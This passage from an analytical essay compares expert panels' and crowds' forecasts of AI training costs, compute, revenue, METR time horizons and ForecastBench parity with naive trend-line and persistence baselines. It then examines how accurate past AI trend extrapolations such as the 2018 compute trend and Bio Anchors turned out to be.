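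A later trend estimate would have done better. Epoch AI estimated the costs of 45 frontier models and found that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. Starting from $10 million in October 2022, that rate gives about $67 million by the end of 2024, slightly closer than the experts' forecast. But Epoch AI's data include GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out after the forecasts, so using its growth rate would rely on hindsight.

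The participants had plausible reasons to expect slow growth. Technology companies were cutting costs, and computing was getting cheaper. Research from DeepMind also suggested there wasn't enough text to train much larger models efficiently. Those who expected more spending pointed to competition between wealthy companies.

A smaller crowd of 17 forecasters did better on the Metaculus question, which opened in June 2023. Their median for the first result was $127.7 million, an error of 1.4. The natural starting value for a baseline is $60 million, Epoch AI's estimate for 2023. Persistence at that value has an error of 3.0, and half a year of growth at 2.4 times a year gives $93 million, an error of 1.9.

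This win is uncertain. The crowd's median probably dates from shortly before the question closed, when forecasters had months of news that a line drawn in June would not reflect. The starting value is also an estimate. If the record in June was really between $82 million and $160 million, the line comes closer than the crowd.

### What the XPT growth rates mean

Hadshar also converted the XPT forecasts into growth rates and compared them with the inputs to an Epoch AI model of when transformative AI will arrive. Efficiency growth in the table is the yearly fall in the compute needed for the same result, which Hadshar gives in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

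| | Growth in spending per year | Growth in efficiency per year | The same, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% | 0.09 to 0.20 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Experts | 5.7% to 19.5% | 0.15 to 0.23 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Epoch AI | 34% to 91.4% | 0.21 to 0.65 | 1.6 to 4.5 |

The XPT rates for spending growth are averages over 2024 to 2050, while Epoch AI's much higher range comes from recent trends. If spending grew by a factor of 2.4 a year for four years and then stopped growing, it would average about 14% growth a year over the 26 years, which is within the experts' range. If $60 million grew at 91.4% a year until 2050, it would reach over $1,000 trillion, around ten times the world's current annual output. A forecaster could therefore agree with Epoch AI about the next few years and still give a low long-run average. The 2024 medians are better evidence that participants expected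 too little.

The ranges also measure different things. Epoch AI gives an 80% interval for the growth rate. The XPT ranges come from the participants' median 5th and 95th percentile forecasts of the quantities themselves.

The efficiency forecasts cover only 2024 to 2030, so they are easier to compare with a trend. Forecasters estimated how much less compute it would take to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By May 2019 the improvement was 44-fold. One XPT team extended that rate and got 382-fold by the end of 2024 and 9,768-fold by the end of 2030, an increase of 0.235 orders of magnitude a year. Both groups' ranges lie below this rate, though the top of the experts' range almost reaches it.

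Some participants argued that such rapid improvement usually slows down. Others noticed that nobody was submitting new results to the leaderboard OpenAI had set up to track it. Without new submissions, a persistence forecast of 44 can score best even while algorithms keep improving. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that they did keep improving, since the old trend is close to the bottom of its range. But that estimate also covers language models, so it can't show who was right about image classifiers.

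### Platform questions on training compute

In the tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned, Metaculus' crowd overestimated growth in compute, but some of the compute questions were about general supercomputers. The results were different for questions about AI training runs.

Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) opened in January 2021 as a group of questions about different dates. A petaFLOPS-day is the work of a computer that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For one of the dates, the median of 43 forecasters was 16,980 petaFLOPS-days, about 1.3 times the 13,500 that Metaculus gave as the result.

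GPT-3 had used 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, according to Jones, who writes about software engineering. A persistence forecast of that value is off by a factor of 3.7. The trend forecast depends on the growth rate used, and the figures here assume the date was about a year after the question opened. The research group AI Impacts had publicised an estimate that the compute in the largest runs was doubling every 3.5 months, which gives about 39,000 and is off by a factor of 2.9. In 2022 researchers using a broader set of models found a doubling time of about six months, which gives 14,560 and is off by a factor of 1.1. The crowd therefore beat the 3.5-month trend, which was known in January 2021, but did slightly worse than the six-month trend, which had not yet been published.

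The result is somewhat uncertain, because another version of the page lists it as 321,000 alongside the same forecast. Both versions show the same positive Baseline score, which compares the crowd's forecast with a flat distribution. The crowd put half its probability between 7,700 and 37,300, so it would probably have scored worse than the flat distribution if the result had been 321,000. The lower figure therefore seems right.

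Metaculus asked about training compute again in October 2022, in a tournament on 30 measures of human progress from Our World in Data. Its Pro Forecasters come from the top 2% of the site's forecasters. According to Metaculus's summary of their reasoning, they expected compute to double about every ten months for at least the next few years, which means growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. The six-month doubling time was public by then and implies growth by a factor of four a year. Over three years, the record would grow 12-fold at the Pros' rate and 64-fold on the trend.

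So far, the trend's rate looks more accurate than the Pros' forecast. *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) reports that growth rate for 2010 to May 2024. This isn't a direct test of the forecast, because an average over 14 years could hide a slowdown in the last two. But the Pros' forecast of ten months implied slower growth than the trend, and there is little sign here that this caution made it more accurate.

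The Pros used trends too. To forecast the speed of the fastest supercomputer, one of them started from 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022 and multiplied by 1.53 a year, the average growth since 2011. For the 75th percentile, they used 1.74, the average since 1993. These rates give 3.9 × 10¹⁸ and 5.8 × 10¹⁸ by 2025. Combining forecasts like this partly means averaging trend lines with different start dates, so the crowd's forecast may not differ much from a single sensible trend line.

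### Outcomes that are themselves estimates

AI laboratories now rarely disclose how much compute they use, so forecasting questions about it often have to rely on estimates. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, and will resolve the question using developers' statements or Epoch AI's estimates.

Using the same organisation's estimates for both the past values and the outcome can favour the trend line, because any error in the organisation's method affects both. For example, if it always puts compute at half the true figure, a line through its data will still forecast its next estimate correctly, while a forecaster who knows the true figures will appear too high by a factor of two.

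Epoch AI calculates the cost of a training run from hardware depreciation and energy use, relying on press reports where developers disclose nothing. When it estimated the full cost of developing a model, staff accounted for 29% to 49%, so including them makes a model 1.4 to 2 times as expensive. The crowd of 17 had an error of 1.4 on the Metaculus question, so a different definition of cost could have made its forecast look much better or much worse.

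Forecasters on Metaculus (2024) gave a 90% chance to a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Metaculus annulled the question in January 2025, so the forecast can't be scored.

### Revenue

Revenue figures are also uncertain, but the main problem with the AI Digest survey was the starting value. Participants forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, after being told that the current figure was $4.7 billion. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

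The $4.7 billion figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the end-of-2024 figure at $6.4 billion ($5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic). Many participants reasoned that revenue would grow two- to threefold in a year, so doubling and tripling are the obvious trend rules to try.

| Rule | Error from the stated $4.7 billion | Error from the corrected $6.4 billion |
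|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Doubling | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Tripling | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Crowd | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The crowd easily beats persistence and doubling from either starting value. It beats tripling from the stated figure but loses to tripling from the corrected one. Switching to the corrected figure lowers the crowd's skill score on the logarithmic scale from 0.16 to −0.40, although its forecast is the same. The winner also changes with the starting value for any other growth factor between 2.5 and 3.4. Below that range the crowd wins from both starting values, and somewhat above it the trend wins from both.

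It might seem unfair to give the baseline a figure that the participants didn't have. But an analyst who knew only that the $4.7 billion dated from August could have allowed for 16 months of growth instead of 12. Tripling every 12 months then gives $20.3 billion, an error of 1.5, which beats the crowd without any later revenue data. (This slightly overcorrects if the figures for the other two companies were more recent.)

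The old figure probably made the crowd's forecast less accurate too. The crowd's median was 3.4 times the stated revenue. If participants had applied the same multiple to $6.4 billion, they would have forecast $21.8 billion, an error of 1.4, and beaten a forecast that tripled the same $6.4 billion. So we can't conclude that they were worse than a trend line at judging growth.

The growth rates of two to three times a year are what the participants believed the trend to be, so these rules depend partly on the crowd's judgement. A proper naive baseline would use growth rates calculated from the companies' past revenue. Any rate between two and three times would have underestimated 2025 revenue, which grew about 4.8 times during the year.

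Epoch AI considered whether participants had confused annualised revenue with the lower total for the year. Of the participants' 33 explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two referred to the full year, and 22 were unclear. The survey's starting figure was annualised, so anyone who simply multiplied it would still have forecast annualised revenue.

Participants were also too sure of their revenue forecasts. Only 57.7% of their 80% intervals contained the result, compared with 81% on the survey's benchmark questions. Most expected rapid progress in AI but still underestimated revenue.

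### Public concern

The crowd made the opposite mistake and forecast too high on the survey's last question, which asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. That share averaged 0.38% from September to December 2024, or 0.45% from March to December. The crowd's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was 0.625%.

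Persistence was clearly more accurate than the crowd. It missed by about 0.2 percentage points, depending on the starting average, while the crowd missed by almost 1.4. Persistence was off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and the crowd by a factor of 3.2.

A trend line isn't much use for a share this small with no clear trend, so persistence is the more sensible rule. In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.4% is four people, so one or two different answers could turn a rise into a fall. The average for the later months is the lower of the two, which suggests that concern fell during 2024.

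Some participants expected concern to jump because of job losses or worries about AI safety, and a few forecast more than 5%. Epoch AI suspects that many others just picked a round number such as 1% or 2%. Even a forecast of 1% was more than twice the starting value and would have missed by 0.375 points, more than persistence did.

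## How far do expert panels depart from the trend line?

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a more select group than the volunteers in the AI Digest survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three monthly surveys.

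On many questions, panellists give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median, so the institute can build a distribution for the whole panel. About half of the variation in that distribution comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If "variation" here means variance, the spread of the medians alone would understate the panel's uncertainty by about 30%.

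The current value that participants see can be wrong, as in the AI Digest survey. Panellists were told that Americans used generative AI in 2% of their work hours, and the median expert forecast was 18% by 2030. Murphy and colleagues later used a starting value of 4.1%, from a newer version of the same study, which reduces the implied growth from 9 times to about 4.4 times.

The institute didn't score any of the three forecasts below against a naive baseline. The trend lines for time horizons and coding are reconstructions, while the one for AI forecasting ability comes from the institute's own researchers.

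### A record that doubled during the survey

In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the best 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

That left 255 days for the record to grow, and the trend forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate as about seven months, which is close to 207 days. In January, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks and estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Both estimates are for the 50% horizon. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, but not until May, too late for panellists who answered in April to use.

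| Doubling time | Fitted to | Forecast, counting from 20 April | Forecast, counting from 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 50% horizon | 3.5 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 4.2 months | 80% horizon | 6.0 hours | 7.8 hours |
| 89 days | 50% horizon | 10.9 hours | 16.1 hours |

Using the growth rate of the 50% horizon is reasonable because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the two trends as very similar. Experts and superforecasters were therefore almost exactly on the slowest line and far below the other two. The reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% range 3.7 to 5.1). Over 255 days, that range gives 4.7 to 7.2 hours, all above the panel's medians.

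In the last column of the table, the trend line starts when the record was set instead of when the survey opened. METR fits its trends to models' release dates, and it can take weeks to measure a model. For example, it added GPT-5.4 to its results on 10 April and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15 April. The 1 March date is only an illustration, but starting 50 days earlier raises the forecasts by between 18% and 48%. The earlier start is fair only if the question also counts models that come out in late 2026 but that METR measures in 2027. If METR has to publish the figure by 31 December, the delay also takes time off the end of the period, and 255 days is about right.

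On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. The record has now risen by more than half the gain that each of the three groups expected, so all three will beat persistence (a forecast of no change) unless METR revises the figure down.

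Beating the trend will be harder. On a logarithmic scale, the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours will be closer than the 4.2-month line's 6 hours only if the outcome is below about 4.5 hours. For that to happen, the record could grow by only 46% in the 237 days after 8 May, a doubling time of more than 14 months. Progress would have to be less than half as fast as on the slowest line in the table.

There were good reasons to expect some slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* predicts one for 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so fast. Another reason appeared in October in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, but above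 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A tenfold gain from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 80% record passed through the easier range on its way to 1.5 hours, so a line fitted to those years may be too steep for later ones. However, the record then doubled in May, well inside the harder range.

METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update uses far longer tasks than the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. Continued exponential growth would favour the trend lines. But if the institute settles its question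 with the new tasks, part of any change since April could come from the tasks rather than the models.

METR's old task set had few tasks long enough to test the newest models, and METR warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable on it. The shortage of long tasks also affects the 3-hour record, even though it is below that limit, because METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same fitted curve. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and its 50% horizons for recent models fell by up to 20%. An error of that size in the May figure would put the true record between 2.5 and 3.7 hours, a range that includes all three medians. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* claims that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

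The panel departed much further from the trend when the institute asked about a fixed target. The median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, the slowest trend line reaches eight hours in September 2027, and the line that doubles every 4.2 months reaches it in February 2027.

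The experts' two answers are consistent only if progress slows sharply. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, but reaching eight hours by the middle of 2030 means doubling only about every 34 months after that. The wording may explain part of this slowdown, because succeeding on 80% of all tasks of eight hours *or more* is harder than having an 80% horizon of exactly eight hours. People may also answer "when" questions more cautiously than "how much" questions. If these effects are small, the median expert expected progress to roughly follow the long-run trend for eight months and then slow to about a fifth of that pace.

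### One problem out of fifteen

The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of very difficult programming problems, looks like a clear failure. In a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

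The 33% score came from problems dated July to September 2025, while the 14% forecast was for 2026. The benchmark's owners keep adding problems, and later sets may be harder. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the 33% still counts, and the question will resolve at that figure or higher. The forecast is therefore at least 19 points too low, even if no system does as well on newer problems.

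The set also had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one, so the record was about 7%, and the panel's median forecast of 14% meant solving one more. GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, the usual 95% interval for its underlying success rate is about 15% to 58%, and even the low end is slightly above the panel's median. The reader added that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no AI had solved before.

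This test has so little history that a trend line for it has to use a growth rate from other benchmarks. The four benchmarks in the AI Digest survey that are scored as percentages gained about 1.4 logits on average during 2025, using the corrected starting scores. Adding a year of that growth to 7% gives 22%, which is closer to the result than the panel's forecast was. The slowest of the four rates gives 13%, almost the same as the panel's forecast, and the fastest gives 37%.

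This baseline isn't a fair test, since it uses a few results from the very end of 2025 and was drawn after the outcome was known. It is also fragile, because if one of the earlier models had solved a second problem, the average rate would have given 38% instead of 22%. The panel did beat persistence, which misses by at least 26 points. So far, the median expert seems to have expected progress at about the pace of the slowest comparable benchmark.

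### When will AI match the best forecasters?

ForecastBench is the institute's yes-or-no forecasting test for people and language models. Its trend line is the only one of the three that the test's makers published in advance. Half of the overall score comes from questions generated from data series such as share prices, and half from questions on prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Scores are Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty, and lower is better.

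*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, where lower is better. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation had them matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) updated the extrapolation a few months later with new systems and reported the same month, with a slightly narrower interval.

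Even this line depended on how the questions were grouped and which models were included. In the October analysis, separate lines for the two kinds of question reached the superforecasters' level in March and June 2026, both earlier than the line for the combined score. The market line was also partly an artefact, because the best model, GPT-4.5, had seen the market prices and mostly copied them (its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices). Among models that saw no prices, scores on market questions were improving more than twice as fast.

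The panel expected a longer wait. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median forecasts, published in February 2026, for when AI would *surpass* the superforecasters' score: 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters' accuracy. For the best system, built by Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap in the superforecasters' favour at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14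 to 0.16.

Parity in this sense is easier to reach than the panel's target, because it means only that the data can't separate the two. A benchmark with fewer questions would show parity sooner just because it is noisier. Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with a company that builds AI forecasters, also treats the result as "statistically indistinguishable" and not as proof of equality. On a trend line, AI matches and overtakes superforecasters at the same moment, when the estimated scores cross. They had not quite crossed by the time of economist Tim Harford's column *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), which gives superforecasters 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and the public 62.8 on a scale where higher is better.

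The extrapolation to November 2026 therefore looks close to right, but the July announcement alone doesn't prove the panel wrong. If we read the superforecasters' median of "2028" as the middle of that year, it will be closer than the trend line only if AI pulls clearly ahead after about September 2027. The cutoff is September 2028 for the experts' median and early 2030 for the public's.

### The ageing human baseline

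Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison includes no human forecasts after July 2024. Superforecasters answered once, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Current systems answer different questions, so the institute uses a statistical method to compare them with the superforecasters. It concedes that this method becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

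Some panellists had raised a related problem with the forecasting question. The institute keeps testing new systems, so one may eventually pass a fixed mark by luck. Suppose ten systems are all slightly worse than superforecasters and each has a 20% chance of scoring better by luck. If their luck is independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. In practice the chance is lower, because systems tested on the same questions share much of their luck. This helps to explain how a superforecaster could give an early date and still think the milestone would mean little.

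Good Judgment also argues that looking things up helps more than judgement on many questions. Even the market questions include one on whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. It is also unclear how much the best systems rely on market prices. Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they had been given and found that, after allowing for the number of tests, none had clearly beaten those prices by August. The superforecasters' median hadn't either. If nobody can clearly beat the market price, a system that stays close to it will rank near the top without adding much of its own.

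Comparisons with current human forecasters partly answer the objection. Good Judgment cited Metaculus' professional forecasters, who had beaten AI by a wide margin in earlier contests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In September, an AI system took first place in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Together with ForecastBench, these results are fairly convincing evidence that AI and human forecasters are nearly equal on short-term questions, but they don't show that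 AI has pulled ahead.

### Three misses or three unfinished questions?

In all three cases, at least one group's median was well below a defensible trend line, and the early evidence favours faster progress. This fits the 2022 tournament, in which most participants also underestimated AI progress. But the cases are not independent, because the same panel made all the forecasts and a period of rapid progress in language models affected every outcome.

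They also aren't a random sample of LEAP's questions. The institute drew attention to the coding forecast because it had already proved too low. A forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong early, because the record could still rise before the deadline. On a less newsworthy question, about the capacity of the world's largest data centres, the median expert expected growth from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, which is within the International Energy Agency's projection of 62 to 108.

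The Forecasting Research Institute has published an accuracy report on its 2022 tournament but apparently not yet on LEAP. LEAP's first sizeable batch of questions, including those on the 80% horizon and the coding test, covers the period to the end of 2026. Because LEAP collects quartiles, a report on these questions could test the experts' 25th and 75th percentiles as well as their medians. An outcome of 7 hours on METR's tasks, for instance, would be a much worse miss if most experts had put their 75th percentile at 4 hours than if they had put it at 8.

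## How accurate are the trend lines themselves?

LEAP's experts mostly forecast slower progress than the trend lines did, but that counts against the experts only if the trend lines tend to be right. Farmer and Lafond had enough data on technology costs to test trend lines with 6,391 hindcasts. There is far less data on AI, and AI trend lines have missed by anywhere from a few percentage points to a factor of a thousand.

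### Hindcasts on benchmark scores

Pimpale and colleagues, whose forecasts for January 2026 came up earlier, chose their method by hindcasting. They took 38 language models with scores on six benchmarks, sorted them by release date and split them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each candidate method to the oldest group and forecast the next one, then repeated this with the two oldest groups and the three oldest. They measured error only on models that set a record.

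They compared six rules. Two fit an S-shaped curve (a straight line on the logit scale) directly to release dates or to training compute. The other four work like the forecasts they published, first extending a general measure of ability and then converting it into a benchmark score. The general measure is either a model's Chatbot Arena rating or an average of its benchmark scores, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

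| General measure | Forecast from release date | Forecast from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Weighted average of benchmarks | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The 12.5-point error came from fitting a straight line to logit scores over time. Forecasting a general measure first and then converting it to a score cut that error by a quarter to a third. Much of the remaining error probably comes from the conversion rather than from extending the trend. In a separate test on all the models, not just the record-setters, converting known Chatbot Arena ratings to scores gave an error of 8 points.

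These hindcasts are a weak test because few models set records and some test periods were only two months long. Pimpale and colleagues also didn't run a persistence baseline, which forecasts no change. Over two months, that forecast could easily be more accurate than a rule with an error of 8 points.

Their real forecasts, published about eleven months ahead, were less accurate than their hindcasts. Measured against the results Epoch AI collected, their root-mean-square error on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench was 17 points, compared with 9.5 for the hindcasts. (This counts the RE-Bench error as a percentage of the maximum score they had assumed.) Without RE-Bench, it was 12 points. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because nearly all their data came from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two of the three forecasts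 were too low.

Combining many tasks makes a score easier to extrapolate. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) related training compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. One would expect this if each task's score has its own random jumps, because they partly cancel in an average.

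### Joining many benchmarks into one series

Most benchmarks are too new or too nearly solved to have a long history. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by putting all models and benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a rescaled version of it. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score *p* satisfies

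ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) = *α*(*C* − *D*)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope measures how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. On the easy benchmark, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, so B is 2 units more capable. On the hard one, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is 2 units above B and 4 above A. Ho and colleagues do this for all models at once by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They leave out models with three or fewer scores, which do little to link the benchmarks.

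The fit doesn't use release dates, but the capabilities of the best models still lie close to a straight line over time. The line rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval: 0.45 to 0.67). For comparison, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

This lets forecasters apply the general capability trend to a new benchmark that has few scores of its own. If the best model scores 20% on a new test with a slope of 4, a year's progress adds 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 logits, so the forecast is 69%. But a slope is hard to estimate from a few scores, and if it is really 2, the forecast is only 43%. Ho and colleagues add that the newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because most models still score near zero on them, so forecasts made at that stage would tend to be too low. A single capability score also doesn't capture specialisation. Claude models, for instance, do better on SWE-bench Verified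 than their general capability predicts, and worse on a test of recognising places from images.

Ho and colleagues ran one hindcast, using data up to the start of September 2024, and found that the trend line was slightly too low over the following year. They deliberately picked an unfavourable date, just before the first reasoning models came out.

They don't give the size of the error, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The best model they list from before that date is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, which scores 1.81. Extending the line from there at 0.352 units a year, their estimate of the earlier growth rate, gives 2.22 for August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. That is 0.43 units below GPT-5's score, while a persistence forecast, which assumes no progress after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is 0.84 too low. An error of 0.43 is about two-fifths of the distance from GPT-4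 to GPT-5, so "slightly" understates it, though their own line may have been steeper and therefore closer. By their formula for converting capability into time horizons, an error of 0.43 makes the predicted time horizon too short by a factor of about five.

### The 2018 compute trend

The best-known failure of a trend line in AI concerns training compute. In 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI cautioned against being confident that the trend would stop soon.

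The "AI and Compute" trend stopped almost immediately after 2018. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) estimates that the record for training compute doubled less than once in the next three years, compared with about ten times in the previous three. By 2021, a training run on the trend line would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. Extrapolating from the 2018 record instead of the fitted line would have given a forecast more than 600 times too high. Persistence, which assumes that the 2018 record would not change, is normally the weaker baseline for a frontier record over three years, but here it would have been off by less than a factor of two.

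In the spring of 2021 the line stood at about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 100 times the 3 × 10²³ that GPT-3 used. Growing tenfold a year, it would have passed 5 × 10²⁹ by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known run in its overview, used about 5 × 10²⁶, so the line was about 1,000 times too high. Persistence, which assumes no change from the 2018 record, did no better over the seven years, because that record was at least 1,600 times too low.

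A reason for the slowdown was already visible in 2018. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars and that the world's total hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. At constant prices, a $5 million run growing tenfold a year would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. The series had also ended with an unusually large project, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which made the trend line steeper.

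Epoch AI's slower estimate from 2022, about fourfold growth a year, has been much more accurate. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found growth of 4.4 times a year from February 2022 to May 2024. After those 27 months, a line drawn at the earlier rate would have been too low by a factor of only about 1.2. The 90% interval for the later rate runs from 1.5 to 11.8, so the error could be larger. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020.

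A trend line can also predict too little growth, as data in OpenAI's post show. From 1959 to 2012, compute in notable AI systems doubled about every two years. Someone who extended that trend in 2012 would have expected roughly sixfold growth over the next five years, but compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

### How errors in several growth rates multiply

Many long-range forecasts multiply several trends together. The most influential, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train human-level AI. Cotra based the compute requirement on comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain. She then projected growth in effective compute, the amount of compute available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Her median date was in the 2050s.

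It is too early to score the date, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses figures from Epoch AI to compare some of Cotra's growth rates with what happened. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing. She left out the trend towards longer training runs, and she expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year when it actually grew by about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, as the amount of compute grew 3.6-fold and better algorithms made each unit 3.0 times as useful.

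The table shows how such errors combine. It is based on the invented assumptions that human-level AI needs ten billion times the current effective compute and that training runs become 1.5 times as long each year.

| Error in the forecast | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 times | 10 |
| Leaves out longer training runs | 7.1 times | 12 |
| Algorithms improve by 30% a year | 4.6 times | 15 |
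| Both errors | 3.1 times | 20 |

One error alone delays the projected date by two years and the other by five, but together they delay it by ten. Both made growth look slower, so they did not partly cancel as errors in opposite directions would.

Cotra's judgement made the error on algorithms larger than extrapolation alone would have. Her main source was a study of six image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate to 30% because she expected progress to be faster on narrow, well-defined tests than towards general ability. After five years, the 30% rate leaves effective compute too low by a factor of 65, while the unadjusted 68% leaves it too low by a factor of 18. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had researched least.

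The 200% figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their results for different model families range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement.

### When the pace changes

In the 2025 paper that reported the seven-month doubling time, METR noted that it might have shortened to four months in 2024, and later estimates are close to four months. If it did shorten, a trend line at the old rate would be too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 5.9 after two. Those errors are large, but a forecast of no change would be too low by factors of 8 and 64.

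Ho and colleagues find a similar change in their capability scale. Their best-fitting line steepens in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Epoch AI's dashboard shows scores on the Capabilities Index rising 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecast that extended the slower rate from September 2024 would have been about 8 points too low after one year and 16 after two.

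The two measures roughly agree. In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cited a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The agreement is only partial confirmation, because the same reasoning models drove the rise in both series.

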